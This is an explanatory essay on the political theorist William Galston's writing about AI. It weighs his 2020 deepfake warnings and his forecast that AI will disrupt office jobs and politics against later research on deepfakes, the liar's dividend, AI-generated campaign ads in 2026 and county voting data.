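# William Galston on AI, democracy and the politics of AI regulation

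## Who is William Galston, and what does he bring to the debate about AI?

William A. Galston is an American political theorist and former White House official who writes a weekly column for *The Wall Street Journal*. Since 2006 he has worked at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. His main subject is liberal democracy, in which elected majorities govern within limits set by a constitution and individual rights. Since 2020 he has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), including generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. He approaches AI from a political perspective, asking how it will affect voters and office workers and what government should do about its dangers.

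### Theorist, adviser, columnist

Galston took his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1973, published his first book, *Kant and the Problem of History*, in 1975, and taught government at the University of Texas for most of a decade. He was policy director for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, and Brookings' profile *William A. Galston* puts his total at six presidential campaigns. From 1993 to 1995 he was President Bill Clinton's deputy assistant for domestic policy. He worked at the University of Maryland before and after that job, and there he became acting dean of the School of Public Policy and founded a research centre on the civic life of young people. He joined Brookings in January 2006 and later became the first holder of its chair in governance studies, according to Brookings' *William A. Galston to Hold the Ezra K. Zilkha Chair*. His *Journal* column began in 2013 and,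 according to Civitas Institute's *William Galston*, is titled "Politics & Ideas".

His academic books defend a liberalism with room for people who disagree about how to live. *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), for instance, starts from value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine goods and no single scale on which to rank them, and works out what follows for the state. In *The Populist Danger*, a review of a later Galston book, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller called him "an unusual figure", a distinguished theorist who also advises working politicians. In an October 2025 interview with The UnPopulist, *Taking the Dark Passions Driving Our Wave of Populist Authoritarianism Seriously*, Galston said that he used to be a full-time theorist but that events had deprived him of that luxury.

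### Liberal democracy and the populist challenge

The book Müller reviewed was *Anti-Pluralism* (2018), in which Galston explains why the populism of the 2010s worried him. Populism here means politics that sets a supposedly united people against an elite and distrusts limits on what the majority may do. In *The Populist Challenge to Liberal Democracy*, a lecture on the same subject, Galston (2018) divides liberal democracy into four ideas to show what populism endangers. Popular sovereignty makes the people the only source of legitimate power. Democracy adds equal citizenship and majority rule, but it doesn't prevent a majority from doing wrong. Galston writes that the Athenian assembly that condemned Socrates was fully democratic. Constitutionalism gives power a lasting structure that is harder to change than an ordinary law. Liberalism marks off a part of life that no government may rightly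 enter, however large its majority.

Populists accept popular sovereignty and majority rule, but they are impatient with constitutional limits and like protections for individuals and minorities even less. Some scholars partly defend populism as a blunter kind of democracy, on the grounds that it corrects elites' removal of economic and regulatory policy from voters' reach. Galston thinks this defense leaves out something more important, which is how populists define the people who are supposed to rule. They describe the people as one body with one will, wholly virtuous and facing a corrupt elite. No free society looks like that. Under this definition, citizens who don't fit lose their claim to an equal share in government, and compromise with opponents starts to look like a deal with evil. Galston's book, *Anti-Pluralism*, takes its title from this view of the people.

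Galston's explanation of populism changed as he worked on it. In 2013 he thought the cause was economic: citizens had deferred to elites in exchange for prosperity, and the elites stopped delivering it after the recession that began in late 2007. In *Anti-Pluralism* (2018) and a talk at the Carnegie Council, he said that events after 2015 did not fit this explanation, and he singled out Germany's decision to admit more than a million refugees. He therefore added immigration, along with the resentment of less educated voters who believed that the educated looked down on them. To address both causes, he wants growth that reaches small towns and raises ordinary wages, a compromise on immigration, a government capable of acting, and a firm defence of the courts and the press. He also asks liberals to distinguish a policy they dislike, such as a tariff, from an attack on the system itself. In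 a review, Müller accepted that democracy and pluralism must rein populism in, and asked whether either is still strong enough to do so.

Galston was calmer than many who wrote on populism at the time, partly because of survey figures. The Voter Study Group, a bipartisan polling project he belonged to, found in 2018 that 78 percent of Americans preferred democracy to any other form of government. In the same year, 23 percent were open to a strong leader who need not bother with Congress or elections, but Galston pointed out that support for an unchecked leader was no higher than two decades earlier. He reported that this support was concentrated among people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and Donald Trump in 2016, nearly half of whom favoured such a leader and declined to call democracy the best form of government.

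### Fear and anger in political speech

Seven years later, Galston (2025) turned to emotion and speech in *Anger, Fear, Domination*. He argues that better policy will not be enough to save liberal democracy, because in threatening times fear, humiliation, anger, resentment, hatred and the drive to dominate move people more reliably than reason and self-interest do. He calls these the dark passions and regards them as permanent possibilities of human nature, which neither education nor commerce will remove. Whether they stay dormant depends on circumstances and on what politicians say. Galston sees persuasive speech as the core of politics, as exchange is the core of economics. Demagogues use it to stir up the dark passions in order to dominate, but better leaders can use it to calm them. Franklin Roosevelt did this in his 1933 inaugural address, when he named the country's fear and told listeners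 they could act in spite of it. Galston complains that defenders of liberal democracy have neglected this kind of speech because they believe good programmes will win support on their own.

Galston told The UnPopulist that the United States lost 5.3 million manufacturing jobs, almost a third of the total, between 2001 and 2010, and that he could not recall politicians making much of it at the time. In his account, workers took the silence as disrespect and grew resentful, and in 2015 a candidate noticed their resentment. His interviewer, Shikha Dalmia, objected that machines had taken many of those jobs and that the workers' losses fell well short of catastrophe. An audience member asked how the losers from trade and immigration could add up to a majority. Galston answered that intensity matters as well as numbers, and that an intense minority can bend a whole political system. This is plausible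 but rather hard to test. He also granted that his treatment of the passions is static, "a kind of x-ray", so it gives little help in predicting which passion a new economic shock would set off, or when.

The same theory makes him slow to blame technology. At the Brookings event for *Anger, Fear, Domination* (2025), the moderator, Jonathan Rauch, passed on questions about talk radio, social media, algorithms and AI. Galston chose to talk about algorithms. He said that those companies design to intensify people's feelings deserve exposure, and he was open to restraining them if the Constitution allows it. But he also warned against "media determinism". Pamphleteers had the printing press and Hitler had radio, and in his view the dark passions will always find an outlet. The history supports his view up to a point, but it doesn't settle how much worse a particular medium can make things.

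### Checking a party's beliefs against its voters

Galston has another habit, older than either book, of checking a party's beliefs about the electorate against election returns. The model is *The Politics of Evasion*, a paper he wrote with the political scientist Elaine Kamarck for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Democrats had by then lost five of the last six presidential elections, and Galston and Kamarck (1989) examined the party's favourite explanations and called them myths.

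Exit polls cast doubt on the idea that Democratic presidential nominees had lost because they were not liberal enough. Michael Dukakis won 82 percent of liberal voters when he lost in 1988, while Jimmy Carter won only 74 percent when he was elected in 1976. But Dukakis won 19 percent of self-described conservatives, down from Carter's 30 percent. Higher turnout also seemed unlikely to rescue the party. A poll of non-voters suggested that George Bush would have won by more if everyone had voted. The analyst Ruy Teixeira calculated that Dukakis would still have lost by 2.5 million votes if black and Hispanic turnout had been ten points above white turnout. The remaining myth was that Democratic strength in Congress and the states proved that nothing fundamental was wrong.

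The 1989 paper was influential. The institute's president credits it with preparing the way for Clinton, though he has an interest in saying so. Nicholas Beaudrot, who found a later paper by the pair muddled, also described the earlier one as a heavy influence on Clinton's electoral strategy. *Deciding to Win*, a much later Democratic strategy report, names it as its "intellectual inspiration".

After Trump's first term, Galston and Kamarck (2022) repeated the exercise in *The New Politics of Evasion*. They disputed the belief that "people of color" think and vote alike, showing that the Democratic share of the Hispanic presidential vote fell from 71 percent in 2012 to 66 percent in 2016 and 59 percent in 2020. They also rejected the idea that economic issues are the real ones and cultural issues a diversion. The Democratic pollster Stan Greenberg accused them of constructing a myth of their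 own that kept them from seeing the working-class voter. Galston (2022) replied in *A Response to Stan Greenberg on the New Politics of Evasion* that Greenberg did not seem to challenge any of their data. Even if they agree on the data, they can disagree about which programme would win back the lost voters, because exit polls record only who voted for whom.

The habit has not made him a reliable forecaster either. An April 2016 survey found that 45 percent of Americans, and 65 percent of Trump's supporters, agreed that the country needed a leader willing to break the rules to set things right. Galston told the Carnegie Council audience that he had given the result a lot of attention and should have given it more. At the Brookings event in 2025, he admitted that he had not expected Trump to win in 2016 and had said so in public. That mistake is a reason for caution about his predictions of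 how voters will react to AI.

### His work on AI

Galston's known work on AI is small compared with the rest of his career. In January 2020 Brookings published his essay *Is Seeing Still Believing?*, about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or images of people saying or doing things they never said or did. On 10 September 2025 he answered a question about media and AI at the launch of *Anger, Fear, Domination*. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published his column on office and professional work, *AI and the Coming White-Collar Political Upheaval*. The radio programme Point of View carries an extract from it. In September 2026 he discussed on a podcast what government should do about AI.

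Galston's own contribution concerns voters, parties, Congress and the companies that carry political speech. He does not claim to be an expert on how the technology works. In the deepfake essay he takes his technical judgements from computer scientists, including Hany Farid of Berkeley and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, and most of his legal analysis from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Microsoft supported the series in which the essay appeared, and Amazon, Facebook and Google gave general funds to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its findings. The essay still criticizes Facebook sharply.

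His political theory helps explain why these topics drew him. If politics is persuasion, fabricated recordings matter because persuading people across party lines requires some evidence that both sides accept. And if resentment grows where people lose their work and nobody in power seems to notice, a threat to office jobs matters politically as well as economically. Galston's claims about what AI will be able to do are only as reliable as the specialists he quotes, and they can become outdated. But how citizens will respond is his own field, so it is fair to test his beliefs there as he and Kamarck tested those of the Democrats in 1989, by comparing them with what voters did.

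## What did Galston argue about deepfakes, and has it held up in elections?

Ten months before the presidential election of November 2020, Galston wrote an essay for Brookings warning of the threat deepfakes posed to it. He predicted that voters would believe fabricated recordings and that they would stop believing real ones. Fakes that voters believed have so far done less visible damage to elections than he feared. Experiments give some support to his second prediction, though more for written reports than for video.

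### From *Duck Soup* to partisan camps

Galston illustrates the problem with a scene from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. Chicolini, disguised as the president of Freedonia, insists to Mrs. Teasdale that he never left the room. When she protests that she saw him with her own eyes, he asks whether she will believe him or her own eyes. The joke works because the answer is obvious, and Galston fears that deepfakes will make the question reasonable.

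Galston's argument starts with Kambhampati's prediction that detection would work for a while and then become impossible. Galston thought that might happen before the 2020 vote, because Israeli researchers had just released a face-swapping method that worked on any two people without long preparation or expensive equipment. Farid estimated that 100 people were working on making synthetic video for every one working on detecting it. Galston argued that even a good detector would be slow, so a fake could dominate the news for days or weeks. And if the detector gave only a probability, technology companies would hesitate to label anything.

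Galston also expected that a 2020 campaign embarrassed by a real recording would call it a fake, and that opponents would struggle to prove otherwise. Chesney and Citron call the advantage a politician gains from such a denial the liar's dividend. Nobody had disputed the 2008 recording of Barack Obama telling a small gathering that people in hard-hit areas cling to guns and religion, or the 2012 recording of Mitt Romney telling donors that 47 percent of the population was happy to depend on the government.

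Galston thinks voters who cannot establish what happened will rely on the politicians and commentators of their own side, making it even harder to persuade people across party lines with evidence.

This is why he treats deepfakes as a harm to democracy as well as to the person faked. A politician smeared by a deepfake is harmed much as any libel victim is, and a court could in principle compensate her, but it could not compensate an electorate that had voted on false information. The liar's dividend can arise without a forgery, because once voters know that anyone could have faked a recording, they lose a way of holding politicians to what they said in private.

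### A rapid-response team

Galston found most remedies weak. An outright ban would probably violate the Constitution, and copyright and defamation law would rarely help. A 2019 bill, the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, would have required a digital marker and a written notice on every deepfake. Critics objected that it would also cover satire, and that people trying to swing an election would ignore it. Galston was more favourable to Chesney and Citron's plan for Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Under the plan, only companies that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses would keep this protection.

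Since none of this would be ready by November 2020, Galston, writing for Brookings, proposed an interim measure, a nonpartisan "SWAT team" of academic and industry researchers with a hotline open day and night. A candidate could send in a suspected fake and receive a judgement within 24 hours. News outlets across the political spectrum would pledge to label anything the team judged to be fake, and platforms would also remove it. Galston preferred a voluntary scheme partly because it would be faster and partly because platforms' own rules govern so much online speech. He warned that if the companies did nothing and deepfakes spoiled the election, Congress might well take away their immunity. Facebook had recently refused to remove a crudely altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and Galston wrote that in Mark Zuckerberg's place he wouldn't bet the company on carrying on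 as before.

The 24-hour deadline fits his diagnosis well. But the team could only determine whether a recording was genuine, which helps most when the damage comes from people being fooled.

### Do voters believe the fakes?

Other writers shared Galston's fear for 2020. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Nathan Colaner and the computer scientist Michael Quinn, and points out that the disruption never came. Politicians did great harm after that election with the ordinary spoken lie that it was rigged. The article also describes a 2023 advertisement in which Ron DeSantis's campaign used fabricated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the Covid adviser whom many Republicans disliked. Half a year later, DeSantis had dropped out and endorsed Trump, who went on to win the presidency.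 The researchers Łabuz and Nehring analyzed deepfake attempts in other countries and likewise found little effect on election results.

*Deepfakes and Democracy* describes how a cloned voice had already fooled an employee of a British energy company into paying fraudsters, although he knew the chief executive they were imitating. This answers a reply that someone who shares Galston's view could make, that the fakes weren't yet good enough. A political fake needs only to fool people glancing at their phones. The article explains the lack of an observed effect by arguing that politics in many countries is already so full of spin and lies that deepfakes can't make it much worse. That explanation is gloomier than anything in Galston, and hard to test. The lack of an observed effect is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody can rerun a close election without the fake.

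Counts of what people posted are consistent with this. Researchers who studied a Purdue University database of political deepfakes, focusing on the 2024 presidential election, reported at Tech Policy Press that most were not meant to mislead. Some were satire, some promoted a cause, and many flattered a candidate. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), researchers found that most fakes came from obscure accounts and reached small audiences. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most other political images. These findings don't rule out the scenario Galston took from Chesney and Citron, in which one well-timed forgery tips an election.

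In experiments, however, fakes have hurt politicians even when viewers doubted them. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported on a study by the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and his colleagues. In 2021 they showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine political speech or a fabricated one. The American fake showed Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Participants found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they were the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check further lowered belief in the video but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

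The fabricated speeches were wildly out of character and had small visual flaws, so the study can't show how people would react to a plausible fake made with current tools. But *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, also found that a deepfake with low credibility harmed viewers' opinion of the politician and left them with a false belief. Video may not be necessary for this kind of harm. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, described an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the targets, but not consistently more than the same false claims in plain text.

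### Fabricated advertising in the 2026 midterms

If fakes can do harm without fooling anyone, campaigns don't need to hide them, and in 2026 many stopped trying to hide them. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published in May, reported at least $19.7 million for the new election cycle, equivalent to about 1 percent of all ad spending in the races for Congress and governor. By early September the group had identified at least 164 AI-generated ads and just under $80 million in spending on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a later total of $187 million, from the journalism institute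 Poynter. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because the 2024 figure was close to zero. The Wesleyan researchers found ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and they call their totals undercounts.

Not all of this money bought deepfakes. Some of the 220 videos in the Wesleyan count through 11 October used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Others fit Galston's description. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad showing his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave. More than 70 percent of the videos carried no notice that they were made with AI. Republican campaigns and committees accounted for 81 percent of the ads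 and 88 percent of the money. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, attributed this to the party's more favorable view of AI.

Some sponsors cared little about realism. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes an earlier ad from the same race, paid for by a Republican group called Citizens for Sanity, in which a fake Talarico in a dress sings a parody of "Favorite Things". Few viewers can have thought it was a real recording. Galston's hotline could have confirmed within minutes that it was fake, but the ad would have lost little of its force.

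Galston was right that fabricated recordings would become a normal part of campaigning, but he expected them several years too early and from the wrong sources. His essay focuses on Russian disinformation and forgeries of unknown origin, whereas the best-documented fabrications of 2026 came from American campaigns and committees that bought the advertising space. Their effect on votes is unclear. Ridout thinks voters may absorb the false message even when they recognise the AI, which fits the experiments. But FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire on their sponsors, and mentions the criticism Andrew Cuomo drew for AI-made attacks on Zohran Mamdani in the New York mayoral race.

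### State laws and their limits

In 2020 Galston wondered whether California's new ban on distributing deepfakes within 60 days of an election would survive in court. Texas has a similar law with a 30-day window, and breaking it is a misdemeanour. A weakness of both laws is that they don't cover deepfakes distributed earlier. Citizens for Sanity ran its fake Talarico ads months before the vote, and PolitiFact counted roughly 1.4 million appearances on Facebook by late June. Zelly Martin, a communication researcher at the University of Tampa, told PolitiFact that much of the damage would be done before the ban took effect.

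Disclosure laws are milder than bans and require only a label. A Texas disclosure bill for AI ads passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, and in February 2026 The Texas Tribune (2026) called the field a "free-for-all". Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blamed the patchwork of state laws for the many ads with no disclosure. Broader state laws would fix that but not the whole problem, because a label only tells viewers that a video is artificial. In the Hameleers experiment, even a point-by-point correction failed to restore the politician's standing.

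### Do voters disbelieve true recordings?

Politicians denied real evidence before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Galston claims that realistic fakes will make such denials more effective.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on the question and cites Galston's essay for the point that such denials are hard to disprove. Its five studies surveyed 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In two studies, some participants watched the video and others read a transcript, while the other three studies used only text. In four of the five studies,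 participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story false. In that statement, the politician either stressed that nobody can know what is true amid so much misinformation or accused political opponents of a smear.

With text, both versions of the false denial worked. In the first study, about 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Across the studies, the denials raised support by an average of about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), which is a medium-sized effect in this kind of research. With video, the denials mostly failed. Both versions were tested in two studies, and support rose in only one of the four tests. In that test, in November 2022, accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 of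 a standard deviation.

This is a problem for Galston, whose essay is about recordings, because people trusted what they saw more than he expected. The matter is not closed, though. The one success came in the later study, when only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent. That study also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and Schiff and colleagues could not tell which difference mattered. The wording also varied between conditions, since politicians in the video condition had to claim that the clip was a deepfake, while those in the text condition only denied a story.

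Another of the five studies compared three responses to a scandal reported in text. Calling the story misinformation won more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. The experiment can't show whether liars gain no more today than they always did, or whether plain denials also work better now that people have heard of fake news.

A later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. It recruited 182 people, most of them students, through German-language social media in early 2024. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state legislators slurring a speech, with the suggestion that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one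 legislator scored 4.39 after the lie and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01.

Those are big differences, but the comparison favours the lie because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work. Some of the gap therefore reflects the damage done by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis suggests this too, since only about a sixth of the effect came through participants' greater suspicion that the video was fake. They also wanted participants who didn't know the politicians, which made the test cleaner but less like a real election. Their result would be easier to compare with the American one if they had included a group that saw no response.

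Outside the laboratory, Galston's example from Gabon fits this prediction better than the one he used it for. He wrote that a suspected deepfake may have contributed to an attempted coup there. According to Schiff and colleagues, the allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off the coup. *Liar's dividend*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that so many AI-made videos circulated during the 2026 Iran war that people took a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake.

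### Images, institutions and partisan camps

Some sceptics think Galston overrated recordings. The philosopher Regina Rini has described video as a backstop for testimony, because people are more careful about what they say when a recording could expose them. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* replies that this overlooks a long tradition of doctored photographs. People lived with fakes for generations and learned to ask who had taken a picture and who had published it. Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia at the National Security Council, makes a related argument in *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025), calling for stronger institutional backstops in place of digital ones. In *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he spoke with Lawfare, a national security publication, about the history of fakery, the 2024 elections and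 responses that depend less on technology.

Galston can accept much of this. His rapid-response team was an institution, and its value lay in the pledge by outlets across the political spectrum to honour its judgements. His stronger answer is that if viewers judge a recording by its source, and Republicans and Democrats trust different sources, the two sides will stay divided. The Obama and Romney recordings mattered because both parties accepted them regardless of who published them. An essay at Tech Policy Press supports Wilde's view that institutions are the real safeguard, but describes them as eroding. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans trust elite institutions less and less to separate truth from falsehood, and that AI is making this worse.

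Evidence for a retreat into partisan camps is weaker than these remarks suggest. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people responded in 2024 to a fake recording of Sudan's army chief apparently ordering an attack on civilians. Most distrusted it, but largely because it clashed with their politics, and some who believed it reinterpreted it to suit their side. This is the behaviour Galston describes, but Sudan was at war, and there is no earlier measurement to show that deepfakes caused it. The American experiments partly contradict him. False denials of scandals reported in text won over supporters of the opposing party as well as the politician's own, and hearing a politician claim a story was fake did not lower trust in the media compared with hearing nothing. However, trust was already very low, at between 23 and 33 percent, and a single exposure in a survey can't reproduce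 the effect of years of such claims.

Galston knew that his scheme would work only if both parties and their candidates supported it. By November 2026 Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the AI-generated ads, and they had little reason to let a panel of researchers get those ads labelled or taken down.

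## Why does Galston expect AI's effect on office jobs to change politics?

In November 2025 Galston predicted that disruption to office jobs would change politics, as the loss of factory jobs did in the 2000s. There is good evidence that losing factory jobs had this effect, but the claim about office jobs is still mostly a forecast. By mid-2026 the market for office work had weakened but not collapsed, and office workers differ from factory workers in where they live and how they vote.

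### From farms to factories to desks

Galston opened his *Wall Street Journal* column, *AI and the Coming White-Collar Political Upheaval*, by reporting that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had together made $360 billion of capital investments in a year, much of it in AI development and data centres, and that the pace was accelerating. He wrote that this transformation was not the first of its kind in American history but might be the fastest. In the late 19th century about half the workforce farmed, and by 2023 only about 1.6 percent did. Manufacturing employed about a third of the workforce in the 1950s and about 8 percent in 2025. He attributed much of both declines to technology.

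Galston does not give annual rates, but a rough calculation from his figures shows why speed matters to his argument. Farming's share of the workforce fell by about 48 percentage points in the 143 years after 1880, and manufacturing's fell by about 25 points in the 70 years after 1955. Both declines come to roughly a third of a percentage point a year, slow enough for much of the change to happen through retirement and through children choosing other work.

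Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster change. In May 2025 he said that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", according to Kritik Bakis' *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs*. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* adds that he thought unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. American unemployment was then a little over 4 percent. Even the low end of his range would add more than one percentage point a year, over three times the pace at which farming and manufacturing shrank, and the high end about three points. The comparison is loose, because people who left farming usually found other work while the unemployed have not, but if anything that makes Amodei's forecast look worse. Roll Call's *Being proactive on AI can head off mistakes of globalization* (2025), which draws the same parallel with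 factory workers as Galston, cautions that Amodei has a commercial interest in keeping attention on AI.

But speed can't be the whole explanation. Galston says the country lost 5.3 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2010. That was a little under 4 percent of a workforce of about 140 million, or 0.4 percentage points a year. This is barely faster than the long-run average, yet he blames that decade for the later revolt. Slow change has brought unrest too. Fortune (2026) describes the depression of 1893, when more than a third of workers in New York were unemployed and protesters marched on Washington to demand a jobs bill. A railroad bubble and bank failures set off the depression, but the move from farm to factory had been uprooting people for decades. Where jobs are lost, and whether the people who lose them can find other work, may matter as much as the pace.

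### How factory losses changed voting

Galston argues that job losses in the 2000s led voters to resent politicians' silence and to support a candidate who exploited that resentment. Economists have tested the link between job losses and votes most thoroughly for factory closures caused by competition from China.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared parts of the United States that faced more of this competition with parts that faced less. They measured each local labour market's exposure by weighting the growth in Chinese imports in each industry by that industry's initial share of local jobs. They then isolated the growth that came from China's increasing capacity to export, to exclude the effect of changes in American demand. They used this measure to compare a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

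Between 2002 and 2010, turnout rose 2.6 percentage points more in the more exposed district, and the probability of electing a Republican rose 11.8 points more. The Republican share of the vote did not rise overall, but the party seems to have gained votes mainly in competitive districts. In presidential elections, the more exposed counties moved towards the Republicans by about one point between 2000 and 2016. That shift is small, but *A Note on the Effect of Rising Trade Exposure* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2016), by the same economists, calculates that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted Democratic in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much and nothing else about the election had changed.

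These results fit Galston's view that an intense minority can change a political system. They also show that the political effects can take years to appear, since imports surged after 2001 but the Republican gains in Congress came only in 2010. Little political change in the first few years after AI layoffs begin would therefore not refute his prediction.

The revolt helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in counties without one, while moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive, and several of the estimates are only marginally significant. Baccini and Weymouth found that layoffs were associated with votes against the incumbent party among white voters but not among others, most strongly in 2016. Their result held up when they took Chinese imports into account, so job losses from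 causes other than trade probably have this effect too.

A harder question for Galston is whether technology affects voters as imports did. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such a strong political effect because its damage was concentrated among less educated men and in manufacturing towns. Technological change has affected prosperous professional cities as well as factory towns, which makes it harder to see and to organise around. It also lacks an obvious foreign culprit. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and finds that workers continue to blame trade and immigration, rather than machines, for their insecurity. It cites Andrew Yang, who made technological unemployment the centre of his 2020 presidential campaign and won little support. Galston could reply that it takes a persuasive politician to tell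 people whom to blame, and that Yang ran too early.

### The job market in 2026

Young graduates should feel the effect first if Amodei is right about entry-level work. In March 2026, 5.6 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, up from 3.6 percent in December 2019, according to a *Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *New College Grads Face a Tough Job Market* (2026). The rate for all workers of that age was 7.2 percent, up from 6.8 percent just before the pandemic, according to an extract from the same report on the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026). Graduates' advantage has therefore shrunk from about three percentage points to under two.

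AI is one possible reason. The columnist Allison Schrager describes a London School of Economics study of 243 million new hires in four English-speaking countries, which found that hiring of new graduates had declined since 2022, mostly in the kinds of industries that are adopting AI. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is driving the weakness. Unemployment has also risen over the past three years for young workers without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI, and 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. Both findings can be true if a general slowdown hit all young workers and something else added to it for graduates.

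Overall US job growth fell to 181,000 in 2025, from 1.46 million the year before, and the country lost 92,000 jobs in February 2026. McNerney (2026) cites these figures in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can’t let it happen* as a warning about AI, but acknowledges that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates.

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of current jobs, according to AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed*. For 2026, the bank forecast that employment in the most affected industries would fall by at least 20,000 a month, with new AI-related jobs offsetting part of the loss. That is roughly 240,000 jobs a year, or about 0.15 percent of the workforce. Farming and manufacturing declined more than twice as fast, so on this forecast AI would not yet be the fastest transformation in American history.

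History also gives some grounds for optimism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that three in five jobs held in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in spring 2026 that "jobs doomerism is likely long-term wrong", according to QOSHE's *Third Way offers game plan for AI job disruption* (2026). Altman has as much of a commercial interest as Amodei, and even if he is right about the long term, new jobs may come too late for the people who lost theirs.

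### Would office workers revolt?

Office workers live in different places from the factory workers of the 2000s. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to estimate how much work AI is already taking over in each county. They counted tasks that Claude completes largely alone twice as heavily as tasks that a person and Claude do together. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 hold three-quarters of the group's population. Exposure varies modestly between states, from 10 or 11 percent of work in places such as Nevada and Mississippi to between 13 and 17 percent in Massachusetts, New York and California. Chinese imports, by contrast, most hurt places that specialised in a few kinds of manufacturing.

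An angry voter in Manhattan can't do much to change a presidential election, because New York votes Democratic anyway. The anger would show first in Democratic primaries and in the few competitive states with high exposure, such as Arizona and Georgia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, thinks it already has. In June 2026, candidates backed by Mamdani, New York's democratic socialist mayor, defeated Democratic incumbents in several congressional primaries. Lichtenberg reads their victories as an expression of fear among professionals whose jobs AI can do. He offers no evidence about why individuals voted as they did, and he concedes that the causality is contested. Muro and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that AI anxiety is making people vote Democratic, and they note that education and other older factors explain much of the pattern.

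The only direct study of AI and votes among these works found a result contrary to Galston's expectations, but it measured hiring rather than the job losses his argument is about. Antoniades and colleagues compared the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, using the number of AI-related job vacancies per unemployed person in each county. A typical difference between counties (one standard deviation more vacancies) went with a gain of 3.4 percentage points for the Democrats. They argue that moderate voters rewarded the governing party for a stronger local economy, and that the new jobs attracted educated people, who lean left. Because the Democrats held the presidency, the result can't fully separate support for the left from support for whoever was in power. The study also doesn't show how job losses would affect votes, though Antoniades and colleagues expect frustration and a possible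 backlash against incumbents where demand for labour is weak.

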